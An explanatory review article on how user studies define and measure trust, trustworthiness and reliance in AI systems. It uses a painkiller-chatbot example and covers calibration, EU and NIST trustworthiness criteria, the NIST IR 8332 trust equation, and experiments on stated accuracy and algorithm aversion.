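# Trust in AI as a design goal: how studies with people measure trustworthiness, trust and reliance

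## What do trust, trustworthiness and reliance mean?

Research on trust in AI studies how people judge AI systems, what they expect of them and whether they act on the output. It grew out of human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and now overlaps with explainable AI (XAI), which develops ways to make a model's outputs understandable to users. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024) trace the history of trust research to the 1980s, when interest in computer-based decision aids surged. Engineers worried that people would follow advice that was plainly wrong and ignore advice that was right. Both worries also apply to present-day chatbots. Most of the vocabulary is still in use too, although writers use it loosely and often mean different things by "trust".

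### A question for a chatbot

Suppose a man who takes tablets for high blood pressure hurts his back and asks a chatbot whether he can add an over-the-counter painkiller. The chatbot answers yes and gives two paragraphs of reasons. He can follow the reasons, but he cannot fully check them because he has no training in pharmacology.

**Trustworthiness** means the properties of a system, and of those who run it, that would justify trusting it. For the chatbot, these include how often it is right about drug combinations and how carefully its maker tests and maintains it. The man's judgement of those properties is **perceived trustworthiness**, and it may be wrong. His **trust** is an attitude. He expects the chatbot to help him get rid of the pain safely, even though its answer could be wrong and harm him. **Reliance** is behaviour, in this case swallowing the painkiller. Some studies of automation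 call it "dependence".

A system's perceived trustworthiness can differ from its actual trustworthiness because users see only cues. Schlicker and colleagues describe how the two are linked in their Trustworthiness Assessment Model. According to *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), the model says that users infer a system's quality from cues, and that they infer it accurately when relevant cues are available and they notice and use them. An error rate for drug questions would be a relevant cue. The look of the interface has little to do with the quality of the answers, yet it can strongly sway users' judgement. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) give the example of a person who repeatedly sees a chatbot write excellent poetry and concludes that it is highly competent. That may be a fair conclusion about poetry, but it is weak evidence of how well the chatbot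 answers questions about drugs.

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) points out that, in the same model, a system's actual trustworthiness depends partly on the standards a person holds it to. For example, a chatbot might be good enough for a healthy adult with one question but not for a patient taking five medicines.

### From trust in colleagues to trust in automation

The definitions that AI researchers use go back to research on trust between people in organisations. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as one person's willingness to be exposed to harm from what someone else does. The trusting person expects the other to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control the other's actions. Being willing to be vulnerable is different from finding someone predictable. For example, a manager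 who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but no employee will want to be vulnerable to him. The definition also requires another party, so a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain without trusting it.

In their model, a person's trust depends on a general propensity to trust and on three judgements about the other party. *Ability* is skill in a particular domain. *Benevolence* is the wish to do the trusting person good, apart from any personal gain. *Integrity* is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. These can vary separately. A senior colleague may know the company thoroughly and keep every promise, but have no particular attachment to a junior who is deciding whether to admit a mistake.

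Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, applied this work to machines. They defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable, where the agent can be a person or automation. According to Scharowski and colleagues, this is now the most common definition in research on trust in AI. Both conditions matter. If a pharmacist had already told the man that the combination was safe, the chatbot's answer would pose no risk to him, and he would hardly need to trust it.

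Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness, which is a kind of intention, whereas Lee and See define it as an attitude. Lee and See changed the definition to separate trust from other influences on behaviour, such as workload and self-confidence. They adopt a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The other influences enter between the attitude and the behaviour, so a researcher who calls the intention or the behaviour "trust" cannot tell the effect of trust from the effect of a heavy workload.

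Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, think the two definitions fit together because people form the intention by weighing the attitude against the risk they perceive. They call the intention "trust" and the attitude "perceived trustworthiness". But "perceived trustworthiness" then covers both a general judgement of the chatbot and an expectation about a particular task. The man may think the chatbot is competent in general and still not expect it to help with his own combination of medicines.

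Lee and See also adapted the grounds for trust to machines, since a quality like integrity doesn't easily apply to an autopilot. Their grounds are what a system does, how it works and why someone built it.

| Ground for trusting a person | Counterpart for automation | In the painkiller case |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what the system does, now and in the past | How often it answers drug questions correctly |
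| Integrity | Process: how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation | Whether it consults current drug data |
| Benevolence | Purpose: why it exists, and whether the present use fits the designers' intent | Whether its maker meant it to give medical advice |

Reliability, or how correctly and consistently a system performs, is part of performance. An explanation is any information the user sees about why the system gave an answer or why the answer is correct. It relates mostly to process, though it does not have to describe the model's actual computation.

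The analogy between purpose and benevolence is the weakest of the three, because benevolence between people depends on intentions and automation has none. Lee and See reply that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, and that people readily attribute motives to machines that talk. Later writers do not all use the same categories or match them in the same way. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) pair process with benevolence and purpose with integrity, the reverse of Lee and See's pairing. The European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI have a longer list of criteria. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) recounts a continuing dispute among philosophers over whether a tool can have the commitments that trustworthiness would require.

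### Calibration and warrant

Lee and See's main concern was **calibration**, the match between a person's trust and the system's capabilities. Too much trust is likely to lead to *misuse*, where people rely on the system when they should not, and too little to *disuse*, where they reject a system that would have helped. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. For disuse, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Studies of AI advice usually use the terms **over-reliance** for accepting wrong advice and **under-reliance** for rejecting right advice.

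Trust can match a system's capability on average but still be too high or too low in particular cases. Lee and See therefore add *resolution*, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and *specificity*, which is whether people trust particular functions at particular moments or the system as a whole. A user whose trust has low specificity trusts a chatbot as much on drug interactions as on recipes.

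Calibrated trust also does not guarantee **appropriate reliance**, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes trust as a broad impression of a system, while reliance involves a separate judgement in each case. For example, a user with calibrated trust may know that a chatbot answered 90 of 100 questions correctly, but not which ten it got wrong. If she accepts every answer, she accepts ten wrong ones. If she rejects ten at random, she can expect to reject nine right answers and one wrong one. Part of the confusion in the literature comes from writers who conflate trust and reliance, and Mehrotra and colleagues found no single accepted definition of "appropriate trust".

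Calibration also doesn't specify *why* trust and capability match. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) call trust **warranted** when the system's trustworthiness causes it. They illustrate this with a polished interface. A company with a large budget can pay for both a good model and a good interface, so good models tend to have good interfaces, but the interface doesn't make the answers right. A user who trusts the system because of its interface has unwarranted trust in a trustworthy system. This trust does no harm until the model gets worse while the interface stays the same.

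Jacovi and colleagues outline an experiment based on this definition. The researcher measures trust, changes the model's real capability (for example, by handicapping the model or replacing it with an oracle), and measures trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

They also argue that trust always concerns something specific, which they call a contract. Mayer and colleagues had made a similar point by asking "trust them to do what?" A system can be trustworthy for one contract and untrustworthy for another, so anyone judging its trustworthiness has to specify the task.

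### Four combinations

Trustworthiness and trust are both matters of degree. To simplify, we can treat a system as either trustworthy or not for a single task, such as advice on drug combinations, and the user as either trusting or distrusting it for that task.

If the chatbot is trustworthy and the man trusts it, he will probably get safe relief. His trust is warranted if it comes from the chatbot's record on such questions, because it should then fall when the record worsens. If he trusts the chatbot because it writes confidently, he still gets good advice tonight, but he may keep trusting it after an update makes its advice worse.

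If the chatbot is trustworthy but he distrusts it, he spends the night in pain needlessly. His distrust might come from a news story about a different product. It would then be unwarranted, because no failing of this chatbot caused it.

The dangerous case, and the one most warnings about AI address, is a user who trusts an untrustworthy chatbot. The user may still come to no harm, since even a poor system gives some right answers. A single good outcome is therefore weak evidence that the user was right to trust it.

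Distrust of an untrustworthy chatbot is a success, although a designer who simply wants more trust would count it as a failure. Jacovi and colleagues call such distrust warranted when the system's incapacity causes it, and they value it because it lets people keep using an imperfect system for the things it does well. A man who distrusts all computers reaches the same position by luck, and he would stay there if the chatbot improved. (Whether distrust is simply low trust or a separate attitude is a dispute of its own.)

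Wisniewski and colleagues argue that whether someone should use an AI depends on what would probably happen with it and without it, so they object to judging any of these pairs by the system alone. Even a mediocre navigation system is worth following if an accident has blocked every lane of the usual road. By the same reasoning, for the man with the bad back, using a fallible chatbot may be worse than asking a pharmacist but better than guessing.

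### Reliance without trust, and trust without reliance

People often rely on things they do not trust. Mayer and colleagues note that a lack of alternatives can make someone cooperate without trust. Similarly, a man whose pain is getting worse while the pharmacy is shut may take the painkiller he was advised to take, even though he doubts the advice. Lack of time has a similar effect. A clerk with two hundred forms to classify by five o'clock may accept the software's suggestions because she doesn't have time to check them.

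People can also trust a system without relying on it. A nurse may trust the chatbot but keep her own answer because she knows these two drugs and is more confident in herself. Lee and See name self-confidence as an especially important factor, alongside workload, perceived risk and the effort of using the system. They add that an operator may trust a machine and intend to use it but not have time to switch it on. According to Mayer and colleagues, a person acts on trust only if it exceeds the risk they perceive. The same level of trust might therefore be enough for a question about cough sweets but not for one about a heart drug.

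In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) recommend measuring both trust and reliance. Researchers who measure only trust may wrongly assume that people will use the system, and those who measure only reliance may wrongly assume that people trust it.

### Turning the concepts into an experiment

Researchers commonly observe reliance with a **two-step advice task**. A participant answers a question, sees the AI's advice and may then revise the answer. In a laboratory version of the painkiller case, the participant would read about a patient and two medicines, judge the combination "safe" or "unsafe", see the AI's judgement, and judge again. The researchers know the correct answer because they chose the questions.

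The participant's first answer lets researchers tell whether the advice persuaded her or she would have said "safe" anyway. The informative trials are those in which her first answer differs from the advice. If she was wrong and the advice is right, switching is appropriate reliance and keeping her answer is under-reliance. If she was right and the advice is wrong, switching is over-reliance.

The task has drawbacks. Unlike the participants, the man in the example never committed to an answer before he asked. The right decision in his situation may also be unclear, and *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) argues that appropriate reliance is hard to define and score for health questions in general. The study therefore also looks at decision confidence, which is how well users think they can tell when relying on a chatbot is appropriate. Participants may also have nothing to lose. Jacovi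 and colleagues argue that without risk to the user there is no trust to measure, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task gives no evidence about trust.

Every such study involves **operationalisation**, the choice of a concrete manipulation or measurement to stand for an abstract concept. A researcher might operationalise trustworthiness as the share of the AI's answers that are correct, and set it at 90 per cent for one group and 60 per cent for another. Measures of trust differ widely, and Scharowski and colleagues (2022) compare two examples. Lai and Tan asked participants to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine, and measured trust as the percentage of cases in which participants followed the machine's prediction. Cheng and colleagues asked participants to try to understand an algorithm's decisions about university admissions, and measured trust with a questionnaire.

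**Construct validity** is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. Lai and Tan's percentage is a sound measure of how often people agreed with the machine, but a doubtful measure of trust in Lee and See's sense, because a participant who knows nothing about hotel reviews and wants to finish early could get the highest possible score by following every prediction.

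## How does a trustworthiness criterion become a variable?

Researchers usually take the criteria they test, such as "fairness" and "transparency", from lists that governments and standards bodies wrote for developers. They then have to work out, with little help from the lists, what in an experiment can represent each criterion.

### Where the criteria come from

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) are the work of an expert group, which received more than 500 comments on its first draft. The group wanted AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and it set seven requirements:

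- people keep control of the system and can oversee it
- the system is safe and technically robust
- it protects privacy and handles data properly
- it is transparent
- it treats people fairly, respects diversity and does not discriminate
- it is good for society and the environment
- someone is accountable for it

The guidelines also contain an assessment list meant to operationalise the requirements. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the list is mainly for developers and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use). A company can use such a list to check whether it has a complaints procedure, but a researcher needs other questions to find out whether customers know about the procedure or believe in it.

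The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Under the framework, trustworthy AI is valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

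The EU's AI Act makes some of the criteria legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use in hiring. Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and it mentions the tendency to over-rely on output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. Because Articles 13 and 14 concern users' behaviour as well as the system's properties, a developer can't establish compliance from the model's test scores alone.

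None of the three articles applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, partly because the technical standards were late.

A system that conforms to a "harmonised" standard counts as complying with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, records that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had finished one harmonised standard, EN 18286, and were still developing the rest. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, EN 18286 was adopted on 12 July and took legal effect on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in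 the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard covers quality management, including governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle.

The standards closest to the subject of trust are still drafts, so for now a researcher has no finished standard for testing whether a system is "transparent" in the AI Act's sense. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists separate drafts for logging, transparency and human oversight. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes another part of the same series, on accuracy. Public comment on the human oversight draft ran until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked on 27 November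 for more openness about how the standards bodies work.

### Changing the system, asking people and observing them

A researcher can turn a trustworthiness criterion into a variable by changing the corresponding property of the system, which varies its trustworthiness or at least one component of it. The researcher can also ask people how they perceive that property, which measures perceived trustworthiness, or observe what people do, which measures behaviour such as reliance.

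The designs in this table are illustrations:

| Criterion | Change the system | Ask people | Observe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Give one group more accurate advice than another | "This system usually gives correct answers" | How often participants switch to the system's answer |
| Explainability | Show reasons with each answer, or show only the answer | "I understand why the system gave this answer" | Whether participants can predict the system's next answer |
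| Fairness | Have a loan system approve equally qualified men and women at equal or unequal rates | "The system treats applicants fairly" | Whether participants choose the system or a human loan officer |
| Privacy | Delete conversations after each session, or keep them | "I worry about what the company does with my data" | How much personal information participants type in |
| Accountability | Give users a named person who must review complaints, or give them no one | "Someone would answer for a mistake" | Whether participants report an error that they notice |

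Reliability is the easiest of the five criteria to vary in the system itself, because participants can notice wrong answers if they receive feedback or know enough to spot the errors. They mostly can't observe privacy or accountability during a one-hour session. If two chatbots display the same privacy notice and one of them secretly sells the conversations, participants will rate them alike. Researchers therefore usually vary a *description* of such a property and learn how people respond to a claim.

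### Fairness, privacy and accountability in user studies

A researcher who wants to vary the fairness of the system itself first has to choose a definition. A loan system might approve the same share of men and women, or it might make mistakes equally often for both. These definitions can conflict when repayment rates differ between the groups. An applicant who sees only her own result can't tell whether the system meets the chosen definition.

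In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) made fairness a variable by changing what participants read about an algorithm. The participants did paid tasks on an online platform, and the algorithm decided which workers would get a special qualification. The researchers varied whether it decided in the participant's favour and whether it was biased against particular demographic groups. Participants rated the algorithm as fairer when it favoured them, and this effect was larger than the effect of describing it as very biased. A fairness rating can therefore partly measure satisfaction with the outcome, so researchers who want to separate the two have to vary both the outcome and the bias.

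Questionnaires on fairness often borrow from research on justice in organisations, which distinguishes between the fairness of an outcome, of the procedure behind it and of the information people receive about it. Yurrita and colleagues (2023) measured the last two, procedural and informational fairness, in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. Their 267 participants considered loan decisions, and the researchers varied whether applicants received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the decision and whether applicants could contest it. Explanations improved ratings of informational fairness, and the chance to contest improved ratings of procedural fairness. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either rating.

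Human oversight and a right to contest are also ways of holding an organisation to account, so the same experiment could appear in a review of accountability, but its participants rated fairness. An overseer might catch many bad decisions without making applicants feel any better about the procedure, so the result on oversight does not show that oversight is useless. Article 14 of the AI Act is about whether people can oversee the system effectively. To study that, a researcher would put participants in the overseer's place, plant errors in the system's decisions and count how many the participants stop.

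Behaviour seems a more direct measure of accountability, but it is also hard to interpret. Suppose few users of a chatbot report its mistakes. They may not have noticed any, they may think nobody will read the report, or the form may take ten minutes. Only the second reason is a judgement about accountability. A researcher could test for it by planting an obvious error, keeping the form short and varying only whether users learn that a named person reads the reports.

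What people say about privacy can differ sharply from what they do. For *The Privacy Paradox* (2007), Norberg, Horne and Horne asked people which personal information they would be willing to give a company. Weeks later, someone posing as a market researcher asked them for the same information, and they disclosed significantly more than they had said they would. This matters for any chatbot study that measures perceived privacy by what people disclose, although the 2007 study did not involve AI. The man with the bad back may think a chatbot is a poor place for his medical history and still type it in, because he can't get a useful answer otherwise.

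### A worked model: NIST IR 8332

The most explicit attempt to combine several criteria in one number is an equation in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (Stanton and Jensen, 2021), a draft report for NIST. Stanton and Jensen observe that a system can meet every technical requirement and still fail to win users' trust, so their model covers the user as well as the system. NIST presented the equation as an illustration of the factors involved and withdrew the draft on 4 January 2023, a few weeks before the Risk Management Framework came out.

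For a user *u*, a system *s* and a context *a*, the model is:

T(u, s, a) = UTP(u) × PST(u, s, a)

*T* is the user's trust. *UTP*, or user trust potential, is the user's general disposition to trust AI, which may depend on personality, culture, age and experience. *PST* is perceived system trustworthiness. It is itself a product:

PST = UX × PTT

*UX* stands for user experience, mainly how usable the system is, and *PTT* for perceived technical trustworthiness. The latter is a sum over nine characteristics: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. Each characteristic *c* contributes its pertinence multiplied by its sufficiency:

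PTT = Σ p_c × s_c, where p_c = q_c / Σq and s_c = m_c / r

Here *q_c* is the user's rating, from 1 to 10, of how much the characteristic matters for the task. Dividing it by the sum of all nine ratings gives a weight, and the nine weights add up to 1. The value *m_c* is the system's score on the characteristic, and *r* is the risk of the context, from 1 (low) to 10 (high).

In one of Stanton and Jensen's examples, a student uses a system that picks music. He gives accuracy a 9, and his nine ratings add up to 44, so the weight of accuracy is 9/44, or 0.205. The system is 90 per cent accurate and the risk is 2, so sufficiency is 0.90/2, or 0.45. Accuracy therefore contributes 0.205 × 0.45 = 0.092 to perceived technical trustworthiness.

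They stop there, but applying the same calculation to their figures for the other eight characteristics brings the total to 0.288. Trust also depends on the student's disposition and on usability, and the example gives no values for these. If those values were 0.8 and 0.9, trust would be 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.288, or about 0.21.

Unlike a plain list of criteria, the model takes risk into account, so accuracy that is high enough for choosing songs may be too low for choosing treatments. In the other example, a doctor in a critical care unit uses a diagnostic system that is also 90 per cent accurate, but because the risk there is 10, that accuracy has a sufficiency of only 0.09.

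Because the model divides every score by the risk, even a flawless system has a perceived technical trustworthiness of only 0.1 in the riskiest context. Trust cannot rise above that, even with perfect usability and the most trusting user possible. Stanton and Jensen caution against reading the number literally as a chance, but they define it as the likelihood that the user will trust the system with the task. By that definition, the model oddly implies that a doctor in the critical care unit would be unlikely to trust even a system that never made a mistake.

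Adding up the characteristics also lets strength in one make up for weakness in another. In the example, the doctor rates accountability at 10, the highest possible, and the system scores zero on it. This removes only one of the nine terms in the sum, but a real doctor who bears full responsibility for the diagnosis might refuse to use the system.

Stanton and Jensen list several open research questions: which attributes make up a user's disposition, which aspects of usability influence trust and how, how to measure pertinence, what scale to use for sufficiency, and how to rate risk. They also expected the system scores to come from standards that NIST was still developing. It is fairly clear what 90 per cent accuracy means once someone has chosen a set of test cases, but much less clear what it would mean for a system to be 75 per cent explainable.

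The equation also has no term for a user who misjudges the system's measured score. The model is meant to describe how trustworthy a system *seems* to the user, but it uses that score, *m_c*, directly. If the student's music system dropped from 90 to 60 per cent accuracy overnight, its perceived trustworthiness would fall immediately in the equation, even though he hadn't heard a bad song yet. The equation predicts only trust, so a researcher who wants to predict reliance would have to add the other influences on it, such as workload.

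A study could still use the model to separate four quantities. The researcher would set the system's accuracy, ask participants how important accuracy is for the task and how accurate they think the system is, and record whether they follow its advice. She could then see whether participants failed to notice a change in accuracy, or noticed it and didn't care.

### What gets lost on the way

Researchers and participants each interpret a criterion before it becomes a result. For example, a policymaker writes "accountability", a researcher turns it into a sentence about a complaints office, and a participant reads that sentence and forms an impression, which may not be about accountability. She might conclude that the company is large and careful, or that the system makes a lot of mistakes. Her answer to "I trust this system" will reflect that conclusion.

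Even a direct change to the system can alter more than one perception. Suppose half the users of the painkiller chatbot get two paragraphs of reasons and the other half get only "yes". The first group may understand the answer better, but they may also think the chatbot is more accurate, because giving reasons makes it seem knowledgeable. They also spend longer reading, which gives them more time to notice errors. If this group reports more trust, the researcher can't attribute the difference to explainability without further evidence. Researchers can reduce the problem with a *manipulation check*, a question on whether participants noticed the property that the experiment varied. They can also ask about properties that were supposed to stay the same. If ratings of accuracy rise along with ratings of understanding, the reasons may have increased trust by making the chatbot seem more accurate.

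"Transparency" is a particularly difficult criterion because people use the word for at least three different things, all of which appear in the AI Act. Article 50 requires disclosure, meaning that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system. Article 13 requires documentation, including instructions describing a system's capabilities and limits. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in them. Other bodies distinguish the terms differently. NIST's framework associates transparency with what happened in a system, explainability with how it reached a decision, and interpretability with why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user. Portail Qualité lists separate documents on transparency and explainability published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC.

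For the man with the bad back, disclosure means a line stating that he is talking to a machine. Documentation might include the chatbot's error rate on drug questions, say one in ten, and an explanation would give the reasons behind its answer that these two medicines are safe together. There is no reason to expect the three to affect trust in the same way. An error rate of one in ten *should* lower the trust of someone who had assumed the chatbot was nearly always right. So when one study finds that "transparency" raises trust and another finds that it lowers trust, a reader has to check what the participants in each study saw before concluding that the two disagree.

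### Which criteria get studied

Reviews of studies with human participants show that researchers have studied some trustworthiness criteria more than others. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2023), Lai and colleagues surveyed the study designs of more than 100 papers in which people made decisions with help from AI. The AI largely provided predictions, explanations, and information about its certainty. The survey's categories for how participants assess the AI include understanding, trust and reliance, fairness, and satisfaction, but privacy and accountability have no category of their own.

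Researchers have studied fairness extensively outside advice experiments, usually focusing on people who are subject to a decision. *Fairness perceptions of algorithmic decision-making* (Starke and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 58 empirical studies of how people judge the fairness of algorithms. The studies used widely varying concepts and measures, and nearly all came from Western democracies, so their results are hard to combine with one another, let alone with results on advice.

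The imbalance probably has a practical cause. A researcher can change a chatbot's error rate or hide its explanations in an afternoon, and see the effect on participants' decisions within an hour. To vary real accountability, she would need an organisation willing to give only some customers a way to seek redress, and would then have to wait for something to go wrong. Societal and environmental wellbeing, one of the seven European requirements, is even harder to study in a two-step advice task, because most of the people it concerns never use the system.

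## How is an AI system's reliability varied and measured?

Reliability is easy to vary, but researchers who report varying it may have done quite different things. They may have changed the accuracy figure that participants read, the number of wrong answers participants see, how much the answers change when someone repeats a question, the kind of mistake the system makes, or when in the session the mistakes occur. Sanchez observed in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* that automation research had focused mainly on the error rate and had almost completely ignored how errors are spread over time.

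### Stated and observed accuracy

*Stated accuracy* is a figure that the experimenter writes for participants to read, such as "correct on 90 per cent of test cases". *Observed accuracy* is how often the system is right on the cases that participants work through themselves. The experimenter sets it by choosing the cases or planting errors.

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, separated stated accuracy from observed accuracy in a series of online experiments. In the first, 1,994 people did a two-step advice task, predicting for each of forty speed dates whether one person would want to see the other again. The instructions gave the model's accuracy as 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent, or gave no figure. Halfway through, participants saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80 per cent.

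All the participants saw the same forty predictions, so differences between the groups came from the stated accuracy. The stated accuracies were true because the researchers had built four models that reached them on a separate set of 500 people, and all four made the same predictions about the forty dates.

One measure was how often participants switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it. Before the feedback screen, participants who had read a stated figure of 90 or 95 per cent generally switched more often than those who had read a lower figure or none. The stated figure accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in switching before the screen and 1.4 per cent after it. Paying a bonus for correct answers made no detectable difference.

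The second experiment, with 757 people, used stated accuracies of 60 and 90 per cent. When the model got everything right in the first half, the stated figure still had an effect in the second half. When the model scored only 55 per cent, the stated figure had no detectable effect. In the third experiment, 1,042 people saw the model score 55, 80 or 100 per cent in the first half, and then all saw the same predictions in the second. The better the model had done, the more often people switched to its answers, whichever figure they had read. The stated figures in this experiment were further apart, at 50 and 90 per cent, and they had an effect even after a score of 55 per cent. Seeing how the model performs therefore weakens the effect of a stated figure but does not always remove it.

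In the first experiment, people who had read "95 per cent" and then saw a score of 80 per cent followed the model slightly *more* afterwards. Yin and colleagues think participants compared the model with themselves, since only 3.4 per cent had matched its score. This came from an exploratory analysis, but it would explain why a good accuracy figure sometimes fails to persuade people. A study by He and Buijsman used familiar analogies to explain a system's stated accuracy to people predicting loan outcomes. The analogies were not enough to produce appropriate reliance, and the researchers suspect participants overestimated their own ability.

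Yin's participants saw the model's "observed" accuracy only as a summary score after twenty dates, and they never learned which predictions were wrong. The man who asks a chatbot about painkillers gets no such score.

### What happens when people see an algorithm make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had participants play admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. Participants had to choose in advance whether to be paid for their own forecasts or a statistical model's, at a dollar for each of ten forecasts that came within five percentiles of the truth. Before choosing, one group saw how each of 15 forecasts by the model had turned out, another saw the results of 15 of their own, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

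People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even though it was the better forecaster. Human forecasts had 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model's in this task, and 90 to 97 per cent more in a second task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers. Across the five studies, participants who saw both the model's and the human's results were among the least likely to choose the model, although 83 per cent of them had seen it do better. Seeing a human's errors did not significantly reduce the tendency to choose the human.

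The model was not very accurate in absolute terms. In the first study, its forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, against $1.38 for the participants' own, so it missed the target more than eight times in ten. In the larger of the two airline studies, participants who had seen no results expected the model to get about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. Losing confidence in the model therefore partly corrected people's expectations, although it led many of them to bet on a worse forecaster.

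Later work confirmed that errors put people off, but suggested that their greater harshness towards machines is less fixed than it had seemed. In the follow-up study *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same team found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) traced people's avoidance of algorithms to a belief that algorithms, unlike people, cannot learn from their mistakes.

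How people judge an algorithm's errors also depends on whether people or algorithms normally do the job. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) described a college admissions test in which either an officer or an algorithm missed 16 of 30 students who went on to fail. Participants rated how serious and worrying this was on a scale from 1 to 6. When they had read that people normally did the job, the algorithm's errors scored 5.01 and the officer's 4.23. When they had read that algorithms normally did it, the scores were closer, at 4.91 for the algorithm and 4.60 for the officer.

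Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman found in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* that participants avoided an algorithm more after mistakes that even a novice can recognise than after equally large mistakes that are harder to spot. In two of their four experiments, participants also avoided a person after a blatant mistake, much as they avoided an algorithm.

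Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found no bias against answers to economics questions that were labeled as coming from an AI chatbot. This does not contradict the 2015 result, because her participants judged whether individual answers were correct and did not first watch the chatbot fail.

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that the reaction to errors can be fairly mild. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt, with one, three or five failures. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If participants had expected the success rate they had just seen and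 cared only about average earnings, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents to them. Their bids therefore fell by six cents where the value fell by twenty. (They had to write their own prompts, which may be why even the highest bids were low.)

The researchers had also expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, but they found no significant difference. This need not conflict with the work on blatant mistakes, because Müller-Trede and colleagues varied how easy the mistake was to recognise, whereas the diagram study varied how hard the task was and let participants see the result of every attempt.

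In the other experiment, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants could revise their beliefs after seeing AI recommendations. The researchers looked for moments when the AI contradicted something a participant was already nearly sure of and the participant barely changed their belief. After such a moment, participants revised their belief on the next task in 10.7 per cent of cases, compared with 22.0 per cent otherwise. Most of this difference disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between participants, rounds and recommendations. People who rarely listen to the AI will produce more of these moments and also revise less on the next task, so the raw comparison overstates the damage done by an obvious error.

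### False alarms and misses

Many automated aids monitor for a danger and sound an alarm when they detect it. A false alarm occurs when the alarm sounds but there is no danger, and a miss occurs when there is a danger but no alarm. An experimenter can change the ratio of false alarms to misses, while keeping the total number of errors the same, by moving the alarm threshold or by scripting the errors.

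The table shows two invented collision warning aids for drones. Each handles 100 situations, 20 of them dangerous, and makes ten errors:

| | Miss-prone aid | False-alarm-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Dangers that set off the alarm | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Alarms that are right | 10 of 10 | 20 of 30 |
| Silences that are right | 80 of 90 | 70 of 70 |

If a warning aid misses some events but never gives false alarms, an operator should always act on its alarms but keep checking while it is silent. If it gives false alarms but never misses an event, she can relax while it is silent but has reason to check its alarms. Researchers who study warning systems call acting on an alarm "compliance" and carrying on during silence "reliance". Studies of AI advice use "reliance" more broadly. *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006)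 linked false alarms to lower compliance and misses to lower reliance.

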